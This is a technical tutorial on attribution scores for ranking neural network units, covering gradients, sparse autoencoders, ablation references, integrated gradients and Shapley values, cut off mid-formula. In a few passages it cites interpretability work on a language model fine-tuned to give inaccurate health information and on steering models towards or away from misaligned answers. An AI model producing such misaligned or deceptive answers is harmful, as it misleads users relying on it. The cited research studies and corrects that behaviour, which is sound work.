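# Ranking neural network activations by importance with attribution scores

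## What an importance score for an activation is

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, called activations. An attribution score measures how much one activation contributed to a particular output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, use these scores to decide what to study. They score every activation, rank them and examine the highest-scoring ones closely. A large language model has millions or billions of activations, so researchers will probably never closely examine the ones that score low.

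### Layers, neurons and gradients

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new one. A language model first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how each layer adds to that list twice. First, attention heads bring in information from other tokens. Then a feed-forward block, which contains the neurons, works on each token separately. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by its own learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds a fixed direction, multiplied by that activation, to the running list.

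A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To score activations, the researcher also has to reduce these probabilities to the single number they want to explain, called the output measure. It might be the log-probability of the word "Paris", or the difference between the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome".

The gradient of the output measure with respect to an activation is the rate at which the measure changes when the activation rises by a tiny amount. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the measure by about 0.005. A forward pass runs the network from input to output. A backward pass works from output to input, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer to compute the gradients for all activations at once. Scores that take little compute depend on getting all these gradients from a single backward pass.

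### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons do not seem to stand for a single concept, so they are not the obvious things to rank. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this for small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

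For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron takes part in all three. Its activation is 1 when only the first feature is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is. A later layer can recover the first feature by projecting the two activations onto its direction. The result is 1 if the first feature is present alone and −0.5 if another one is, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. When two features appear together, the result for each falls to 0.5, so the arrangement works well only when features are sparse and seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were common, and began to store more when they became rare.

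A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing this packing. It is a second, separate network, which researchers train on the activations x of one layer while leaving the original network alone. It computes

z = ReLU(x·E + b), and then x̂ = z·D + c,

where E, D, b and c are learned weights, z holds the activations of the autoencoder's own units, its latents, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of z. The penalty drives most latents to zero on any given input, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large set. According to the same survey, autoencoders typically have 16 to 128 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. For a layer of 4,096 numbers that makes between 65,536 and 524,288 latents.

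Work from 2026 has weakened the case against neurons. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that superposition caused the early puzzles and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, distinguish what makes a neuron fire from what it adds to the output. They found that neurons often fire on unrelated inputs, but that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a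 set of building blocks as autoencoder latents. Neurons are also far too numerous to inspect, so a ranking is still needed. Below, "unit" means any candidate for ranking, whether a neuron, an attention head, a latent or some other direction in a layer.

### The cost of measuring every unit

Ablation directly measures what a unit contributes. The researcher replaces the unit's activation with a reference value, such as zero or its average, reruns the rest of the network and records how far the output measure falls. If the replacement comes from a run on another input, the procedure is called activation patching. Both methods need a separate run for each unit.

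Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. That count is for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each neuron counted once per token, and each activation needs its own run. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically use an autoencoder with two million latents, and they judged that one run per latent would take too much compute. At a hundred runs a second, two million runs would take five and a half hours and 2.7 billion would take about ten months, for a single prompt. Faster machines would shorten these times, but the compute needed still grows with both the number of units and the number of prompts, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*.

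### The first-order estimate

Calculus offers a way round this. Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one unit's activation a, with everything downstream recomputed, and let r be the reference value. The unit's effect is M(a) − M(r). Taylor's theorem expresses the value at r through quantities at a:

M(r) = M(a) + M′(a)·(r − a) + ½·M″(c)·(r − a)²

Here M′ is the gradient, M″ is the rate at which the gradient itself changes, and c is some point between a and r. Rearranging gives

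M(a) − M(r) = M′(a)·(a − r) − ½·M″(c)·(a − r)².

Dropping the last term leaves the first-order estimate:

**score = gradient × (activation − reference value).**

If a unit's activation is a list of numbers, as an attention head's is, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all units, so the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of units. Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. The second forward pass, on the other prompt, provides the reference values, and this version of the score is called attribution patching. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead use each latent direction's average over many prompts as the reference. They also explain why the score needs both factors. A large gradient identifies a latent that could change the output, and multiplying by the other factor picks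 out the latents that were also active on this prompt.

The estimate is off by the discarded term. Suppose M(a) = a², with a = 3, so the gradient is 6. Moving to r = 2.9 lowers M by 0.59, and the estimate is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6. Moving to r = 0 lowers M by 9, but the estimate is 18. The error grows with the square of the distance, and replacing an activation with zero is seldom a small step. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the discarded term into a dominant quadratic part and a smaller cubic remainder.

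The estimate can also miss an effect entirely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing give the example of a gradient taken on the plateau of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is flat at both ends. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives a simpler example, in which a network doubles its input and caps the result at 1. When the input is 1, the hidden unit's activation is 2, which is above the cap. Its gradient is therefore zero, and so is its score, but setting the unit to zero changes the output from 1 to 0.

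### Cost sharing, pruning and heat maps

Economists had faced a version of this problem decades earlier, when they asked how to divide a joint cost among the people who cause it. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) looked for fair rates that would cover all the costs of a service that an institution buys in bulk and many small users pay for. They used a method from the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. The institution was Cornell University (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984).

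*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) extended the approach from costs to changes in any function of several variables, and showed why gradients at a single point are not enough. In its example, a firm's spending is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, a change of 86. Multiplying each variable's change by its gradient at the final values assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, about 50% more than the actual change. The cost-sharing method avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from the old values to the new. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) applied this method to neural networks and called it integrated gradients. *A Rigorous Study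 of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains a limit of the analogy with cost sharing. A user's demand can only add to a total cost, so cost shares are never negative, but an activation can lower an output.

Engineers also arrived at the first-order estimate through pruning, which makes a network smaller by removing its least important parts. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) called removing each part in turn the "oracle" method, and found it too slow for routine use. Their image network, VGG-16, had 4,224 candidate parts. They instead used the absolute value of gradient times activation, which is the first-order estimate with zero as the reference. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, had dropped this term and kept the second-order one, on the grounds that gradients average out to about zero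 once training has finished. Molchanov and colleagues pointed out that the values on single examples can still be large, both positive and negative, when their average is near zero, so they took absolute values before averaging. In their implementation, the older score took 30 times as long to compute.

The third origin of importance scores is the heat map, which colours each pixel of an image by its influence on a classifier's output. Dhamdhere and colleagues scored hidden units instead of pixels. This has a practical advantage, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing note for autoencoder latents. The same latent occurs across tokens and prompts, so averaging its score over many of them reduces the noise.

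### A toy network with four units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how far apart the possible rankings can lie. It has four units, h1 to h4, and its output measure is

y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.5·h3 + 0·h4.

On the input of interest the activations are (1, 1, 0.6, 10), so y = 1 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.3. The reference value is zero for every unit.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | First-order estimate | Fall in y after removing this unit alone |
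|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| h4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sorting by activation puts h3 last and h4 first, although the output does not depend on h4. Activation size can also be a poor measure of importance in real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested several scores for the filters of an image classifier, which are groups of neurons with shared weights. Using 100 photographs, they compared each filter's score with the fall in the classifier's top score after removing that filter. The correlation with that fall was 0.07 for activation size and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They warn that the test somewhat favors the gradient, because removing filters one at a time is itself much like taking a gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran a related comparison on a language model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information.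 They made two lists of 100 latents, one chosen by attribution and the other by how much activations differed from those of a well-behaved model. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer a model towards or away from misaligned answers.

In the toy network, the first-order estimate and single removal agree on every unit, and both give only h3 a nonzero score. But removing h1 and h2 together lowers the output from 1.3 to 0.3, a loss more than three times the effect of h3. Removing either one alone has no effect because the other keeps the sum at the cap. Their gradients are zero because, at h1 + h2 = 2, a small change in either doesn't change the output. Someone who trusted the two right-hand columns and kept only h3 would retain 0.3 of the original 1.3. The rest of the reference explains these disagreements, starting with the choice of what a score should measure.

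## Deciding what the score should measure

Before computing any score, a researcher chooses an output measure and a reference value. They also decide whether the score should describe how a unit's activation and the output vary together across prompts, or how changing the activation affects the output. Any of these choices can change the ranking.

### The output measure

The last layer of a language model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits l into probabilities:

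p(A) = exp(l(A)) / Σ exp(l), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Taking logarithms gives log p(A) = l(A) − log Σ exp(l). The last term is the same for every token, so it drops out when one subtracts the log-probabilities of two tokens:

log p(A) − log p(B) = l(A) − l(B).

This quantity is the logit difference, which equals the model's log-odds of one answer over the other (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023).

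Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.3. A unit then adds 0.69 to the logits of both cities, which doubles the exponential of each logit. The probabilities become 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18. The log-probability of "Paris" has risen by 0.16, but the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is still 0.92. The logit difference therefore gives this unit a score of zero, which is appropriate for explaining why the model chose Paris over Rome, but explaining why it named a city at all requires the log-probability. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) generally recommends the logit difference because it cancels the effect of units that promote both answers.

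Plain probability is a riskier choice because it barely changes when it is already close to 0 or 1. If a unit lowers a token's logit by 1, a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.27, but a probability of 0.001 falls only to about 0.0004. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains that a ranking by probability can therefore overlook units that suppress the right answer. The same paper reports an experiment that patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, to find where it recalls facts about a subject such as a landmark. The effects were much more concentrated on the last token of the subject when measured by probability than by logit difference. The paper's ratio for this concentration was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference when the reference came from a prompt with other tokens in the subject's place, and 1.74 and 0.77 when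 it came from adding random noise to the subject.

All these measures follow one or two tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole output distribution before a change, p, with the distribution after it, q:

D = Σ p·log(p/q).

D registers changes to tokens that the researcher did not think of, but it has no sign, so units that promote an answer and units that suppress it both get positive values. D is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the actual activations is zero for every unit, and so is every first-order estimate. For a gradient score, the gradient therefore has to be taken somewhere else, such as at the reference value.

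Another option is the loss, the negative log-probability of the token that came next in the text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) contrasts it with the divergence using an imagined model that works out a good answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions but on average makes them neither better nor worse. The part that adds the noise is important when measured by the divergence from the model's own output, but not when measured by the loss. The loss also takes more data to estimate, since a text contains only one of the tokens that could have come next. Removing a unit can lower the loss if the unit is useful elsewhere but makes predictions worse on the prompts under study. Li and Janson prefer the divergence when the aim is to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

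A researcher can check a measure before using it to rank activations. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls an estimate towards itself. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice items and put a sentence about a slot machine in front of each to supply the irrelevant number. Their measure was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched this number. On average, the irrelevant number lowered the measure in all four models. They then compared the fall on each item with the shift in the model's average estimate. When the irrelevant number was high, the rank correlation was 0.75 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but 0.18 in the version trained to follow instructions. A ranking based on this measure is probably a poor guide to anchoring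 in the second model, even though the measure fell as expected.

### The reference value

Every unit in the four-unit toy network had a reference value of zero. Suppose the reference values instead come from a second prompt, on which the activations are (1, 1, 0.2, 10). The output on that prompt is 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.1, compared with 1.3 on the original prompt, so only a difference of 0.2 needs explaining.

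| Units set to their reference values | Fall in y, zero reference | Fall in y, reference (1, 1, 0.2, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 alone | 0 | 0 |
| h2 alone | 0 | 0 |
| h1 and h2 together | 1.0 | 0 |
| h3 alone | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| h4 alone | 0 | 0 |
| all four | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Units h1 and h2 still supply most of the output, but they supply the same amount on both prompts, so only replacing h3 changes the output.

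Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend contrasting prompts because they isolate one part of a computation. For example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Reference values from "The Louvre is in" pick out units that respond to the landmark, while reference values from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" pick out units that represent the language of the prompt. A unit that only represents that the sentence is about a location has the same activation on both prompts in the first pair, so it scores zero no matter how much the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow contrasts to explore and a wide range of contrasts to confirm that a set of units is enough for the task.

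The two prompts also need to match token by token. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one place, so patching puts the activation for "a" where the activation for "city" should be. Many kinds of text may have no well-matched contrast.

The direction of the replacement matters too. Noising puts reference values into the original run, and denoising puts original values into the reference run. In the toy network with a zero reference, noising h1 or h2 alone doesn't change the output. Denoising starts from an output of 0, and restoring either h1 or h2 alone raises it to 1, while restoring h3 alone raises it to 0.3. The three denoising effects add up to 2.3, although the whole output is only 1.3.

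The cap makes h1 and h2 behave like an OR gate, where either input is enough. An AND gate, such as y = h1·h2 with both activations at 1, reverses the pattern. Removing either unit reduces the output to 0, and restoring only one of them leaves it at 0. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising tests whether a unit is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, and that neither result implies the other.

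Using zero or the average activation as the baseline doesn't require a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average "slightly more principled", since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Sparse autoencoder latents are an exception, because they are zero on most inputs.

A small study of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, shows how much the choice of reference can matter. The researcher trained an autoencoder on layer 12 and found a latent that fires when a token appears for the second time. The researcher then removed the layer's attention heads one at a time on 2,000 prompts with repeated tokens and measured the change in the latent's activation. Replacing one head's output with zero cut the activation by 57%. Replacing it with the head's average output raised the activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than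 about 14% when averages were used.

The study covers one layer of one model, so these figures may not carry over to others. The gap also has two possible explanations. A head never outputs exactly zero in training, so part of the 57% may be the network's reaction to an unfamiliar value. The other possibility is that the average misses part of the head's effect. It was taken over the same repeated-token prompts, so it includes whatever the head contributes on all of them. Replacing the head's output with this average leaves that constant contribution in place, so only the zero reference counts it. An average over ordinary text might have given a third result.

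### How far the kinds of ablation disagree

Li and Janson separate two ways ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information the network was using, and spoofing inserts false information. Only the damage from deletion measures how important the original information was. Suppose a classifier relies on one unit to tell two equally common inputs apart. If it lost that information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5, and the divergence from its original output would be log 2, about 0.69. If the researcher instead replaces the unit's activation with its value on the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

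Their solution, optimal ablation, is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of D(original output, output with the unit set to a).

Damage is averaged over the prompts of the task. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage done by many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. If everything downstream is linear and damage is measured by squared distance, the best constant is the mean, but networks are rarely that simple. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

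The comparison of the methods used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". Each of the model's 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks was removed in turn. The table gives the average damage under each method, the damage under optimal ablation as a share of that damage, and the agreement of each method's ranking with the one from contrasting prompts, in which the names were replaced with random others.

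| Reference | Average damage | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this (median) | Rank correlation with contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over the task | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt of the task | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Contrasting prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the three standard references (the first three rows) therefore overstate the optimal figure by factors of about nine, three and six. Their average damages differ much less from each other, by at most a factor of 1.5. The order of the components matters more for a ranking than the size of the damage, and the ranking that uses zero as the reference agrees noticeably less with the one from contrasting prompts than the others do. These figures come from one small model and one task,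 and they describe heads and whole blocks rather than neurons or latents.

Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. It needs an optimisation for every unit, the kind of heavy computation that attribution scores are meant to avoid. When a researcher removes several units at once, the best constants depend on which units those are. Li and Janson concede that a well-chosen constant might trigger a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task.

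### Association and intervention

Researchers often rank units without intervening on them. They record activations over many prompts and measure how closely each unit tracks a behaviour, using a correlation, a difference between group averages, or a linear probe (a simple model that predicts the behaviour from activations). Then they ablate the top-ranked units or steer with them by adding a multiple of a unit's direction to the layer's activations.

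In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that this second step can fail. Their probes detected false answers to medical questions with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But across 16 combinations of models and datasets, steering the neurons most associated with false answers did not reliably reduce those answers. The association also did not single out particular neurons, because 500 neurons chosen at random predicted false answers almost as well as the best selection.

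*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains mathematically why associations and effects can differ. In one of its examples, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI, an association-based method, selected 39 latents for this task. Zeroing its top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although this changed the layer's activations only a quarter as much. Gradients predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it is only an illustration.

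Their general argument starts with an observer who only watches the network. Let H be the list of a layer's activations and M(H) the output measure. The observer learns the value of M only at the activations that real prompts produce. Suppose two prompts give H = (0, 0) and H = (1, 0), with outputs 0 and 1. The functions M = H₁, M = H₁ + 5·H₂ and M = H₁ − 5·H₂ all fit these observations. Raising H₂ by 1 would leave the output unchanged under the first function, raise it by 5 under the second and lower it by 5 under the third. Any correlation or probe computed from the two prompts is the same in all three cases, so it cannot determine even the sign of H₂'s effect.

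Guo and colleagues prove this for every intervention whose average change to H lies at least partly outside the directions in which the observed activations differ. The proof adds a linear term to M that is zero at all the observed activations and has an arbitrary slope in some other direction. The conclusion would not hold if a researcher could rule out such terms in advance, or if the prompts varied in all the directions that the intervention uses. In Guo and colleagues' evaluation, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members and so covered at most 10 directions, in layers with 768 to 4,096 dimensions per token. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the steering change lay outside those directions. Larger groups would lower that share. A researcher who has the network can compute the gradient, which supplies the missing slopes.

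### Three sources of the gap

To compare an association with an effect, one has to turn it into a predicted change. Let Δ(H) be the change that an intervention makes to the activations. A probe fits a straight line through the output as a function of the unit's activation, or of the layer's activations projected onto the unit's direction. Its prediction is

ρ = average change in what the probe reads × slope of the line.

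The first-order effect of the intervention is

α = average over prompts of Δ(H)·∇M(H),

where ∇M is the list of gradients and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two always splits exactly into three terms:

**ρ − α = s + c − e.**

The Stein residual, s, arises when the output is curved, so that the slope of a line fitted across prompts differs from the average gradient. The omitted-variable term, c, arises when other activations rise and fall with the unit, so the probe's estimate for the unit includes their effects. The edit-gradient covariance, e, arises when the size of the intervention varies across prompts with the output's sensitivity to it. The paper gives a small example of each.

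| Nonzero term | Activations across prompts | Output measure | Intervention | ρ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = −2 | x is −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
| c = 1 | x₁ and x₂ are always equal | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| e = −0.5 | x is 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the second row, the probe reads x₁, which tracks the output perfectly but has no influence on it. The third row also shows a problem with α. Setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and has no effect on the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe's estimate is correct, but the first-order estimate is twice as large as it should be.

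### Gradients and probes against real ablations

Experiments are therefore needed to test whether gradients predict real interventions better. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an autoencoder at one layer. They used eleven tasks, including capitals, birthplaces, antonyms, addition and subtraction, and measured output as the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. Their main comparisons were only between prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted across all prompts would mostly pick up differences between answers and lengths.

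For the latents that FDFI selected, the first-order effect of steering was typically only 3 to 5% of the probe's slope. These latents were also ablated one at a time, by setting each to zero, and the results were compared with both predictions.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe | Correlation with real effect, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
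| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.97 |

Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient gave the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it read only the last token of the prompt, where many latents never fire. It predicted no change for those latents, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a wrong sign. When they used probes that read an average over all tokens, almost none of these predictions of no change remained. The new probes still gave a different sign from the gradient in 16 to 54% of cases, and they still overstated the size of the effect.

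The last column matters more for ranking. In the two Gemma models, the gradient's predictions correlated with the real effects at only about 0.6. Gradients in these models are good at predicting whether a latent raises or lowers the output, but considerably worse at predicting by how much.

Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing sets of up to ten latents, which they then ablated on prompts not used to choose them. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope. They beat FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty range for the average advantage included zero. The test somewhat favoured attribution, which picked the sets with the largest predicted effect on the quantity being measured. A large effect is also not always useful, since someone correcting a fault in a model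 may prefer a small change that leaves everything else alone.

### What a unit did cause and what it could cause

The formula for α can be used to estimate the effect of removing a latent or of steering with it. Setting a latent to zero subtracts its activation times its direction from the layer. The first-order effect is minus the gradient times the activation, which is the familiar score with a zero reference, but with the opposite sign because the latent is removed. It estimates the effect the latent had on these prompts. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, whether or not the latent was active. Its first-order effect per unit of steering is the gradient alone, which estimates the effect the latent could have.

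The gradient alone and the gradient times the activation can rank units in opposite orders. If y = 2a + 0.5b, with a = 0 and b = 3, then b caused all of the output, 1.5, and a caused none. But raising a by 1 would add 2 to the output, while raising b by 1 would add only 0.5. A researcher who wants to explain an answer the model has already given should multiply the gradient by the activation. For finding a unit to steer with, the gradient alone is better, because the product is zero for any unit that was silent on the researcher's prompts.

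Scores that measure what a unit could cause also need a step size. If someone records b on a scale ten times finer, its activation becomes 30 and its gradient 0.05. The product of the two is still 1.5, but the gradient has fallen tenfold even though the network hasn't changed. To deal with this, Guo and colleagues give every latent's direction the same length, and in some tests they scale the steps to the latent's largest observed activation.

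The gradient predicts the effect of steering less reliably as the steps get larger. They tested how often the gradient ranked first the latent with the strongest response per unit of steering, among FDFI's selected latents in 28 combinations of model and task. Random choice would find that latent in about three of the 28. With small steps, the gradient ranked it first in all 28, which is close to guaranteed because a small step measures the gradient almost directly. With steps as large as each latent's maximum activation, the gradient ranked it first in 16, and with steps five times as large, in only 5.

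## The requirements an attribution function must meet

Many functions can turn a network's activations into scores, even after a researcher has fixed the output measure and the reference values. It is hard to choose between these functions by experiment. As *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* explains, when a score disagrees with an ablation, the score may be bad, but the model may also behave strangely, or the ablation may have created inputs unlike anything in training. The paper therefore starts from axioms, which are requirements any sensible scoring function should meet, and looks for functions that meet them all.

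Let h = (h1, …, hn) be the activations of one layer, r their reference values and M(h) the output measure. A scoring function gives each unit i a number Sᵢ(M), which also depends on h and r. Most of the axioms originally concerned a network's inputs, but they apply equally to a hidden layer if we treat its activations as the inputs to the rest of the network.

### Five common requirements

Completeness means that the scores account for the whole difference between the actual output measure and its value at the reference:

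S1 + S2 + … + Sn = M(h) − M(r).

The first-order estimate violates completeness on the toy network, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.5·h3 + 0·h4, with activations (1, 1, 0.6, 10) and a zero reference. Its scores add up to 0.3, but the output differs from its reference value by 1.3. Removing units one at a time can instead give scores whose total is too large. For the AND gate y = h1·h2 with both activations at 1, the scores add up to 2, but the output differs from its reference value by only 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of −0.2 then means that the unit's departure from its reference value lowered the output by 0.2.

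A unit without influence on the output should score zero. If M(h) stays the same whatever value hᵢ takes, then Sᵢ = 0. Economists call this the dummy axiom. Scoring units by activation size breaks it by giving h4 a score of 10. Dividing the output equally satisfies completeness but also breaks the dummy axiom, because every unit in the toy network, including h4, gets 0.325.

Implementation invariance means that scores depend on the function a network computes and not on how it computes it: if M₁(h) = M₂(h) for every h, then Sᵢ(M₁) = Sᵢ(M₂). Two training runs can arrive at different weights for the same function, and it would be odd if the scores then differed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example with two inputs, a and b:

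M₁ = ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b)) and M₂ = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b)).

M₁ and M₂ are equal everywhere, because both are zero whenever a is below 1. DeepLIFT, an older method, gives them different scores. It replaces each gradient with the change in a function's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. With a = 3, b = 1 and a zero reference, the input of the outer ReLU in M₁ goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. The ratio is 0.5, so a scores 1.5 and b scores −0.5. In M₂, the input and output of the outer ReLU both go from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1, so a scores 2 and b scores −1.

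Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of output measures are the same weighted sum of the separate scores:

Sᵢ(c·M₁ + d·M₂) = c·Sᵢ(M₁) + d·Sᵢ(M₂).

With a linear score, a unit's contribution to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is its score for the "Paris" logit minus its score for the "Rome" logit. Multiplying the first-order estimates by a common factor so that they add up to the change in output breaks linearity. For example, when both activations are 1 and the reference is zero, the rescaled scores are (1, 0) for M₁ = h1 and (0, 1) for M₂ = h2². Linearity therefore requires scores of (1, 1) for the sum h1 + h2². The first-order estimates for the sum are 1 and 2, and its output is 2, so rescaling gives (0.67, 1.33) instead.

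Symmetry requires interchangeable units to get equal scores. If swapping hᵢ and hⱼ never changes M, and the two units have the same activation and the same reference value, then Sᵢ = Sⱼ. Scoring units by removing them one after another, without putting them back, violates symmetry. In the toy network, removing h1 first leaves M unchanged, removing h2 next lowers it by 1, and then removing h3 lowers it by 0.3. The resulting scores (0, 1, 0.3, 0) meet the other four requirements, but they put h1 and h2, which are interchangeable, at opposite ends of the ranking.

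### Integrated gradients

The integrated gradients method meets all five. It averages each unit's gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual activations and multiplies the average by the unit's distance from its reference value:

**Sᵢ = (hᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂hᵢ (r + t·(h − r)) dt.**

Here t is the fraction of the way from r to h. In the toy network, the activations at t are (t, t, 0.6t, 10t), so h1 + h2 = 2t, which reaches the cap of 1 at t = 0.5. The gradient for h1 is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so its average is 0.5 and h1 scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, as does h2. The gradient for h3 is 0.5 throughout, so h3 scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The gradient for h4 is 0 throughout, so h4 scores 10 × 0 = 0. The four scores add up to 1.3.

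The attributions always sum to M(h) − M(r) because of the chain rule. In a small step dt, unit i moves by (hᵢ − rᵢ)·dt, which changes M by that amount times the gradient of M with respect to the unit. Adding these changes over all units gives the total change in M during the step, and adding up the steps gives M(h) − M(r). The other requirements follow from properties of gradients. Equal functions have equal gradients, the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, a unit that doesn't affect M has a gradient of zero, and interchangeable units with equal values have equal gradients.

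### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives the same scores here by a different route. Start with all units at their reference values and restore them one at a time in random order. A unit's score is the average change in output at the moment of its restoration. Let v(T) be the output measure when the units in a set T have their actual activations and all others their reference values. Then

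Sᵢ = Σ |T|!·(n − |T| − 1)!/n! × [v(T with i added) − v(T)],

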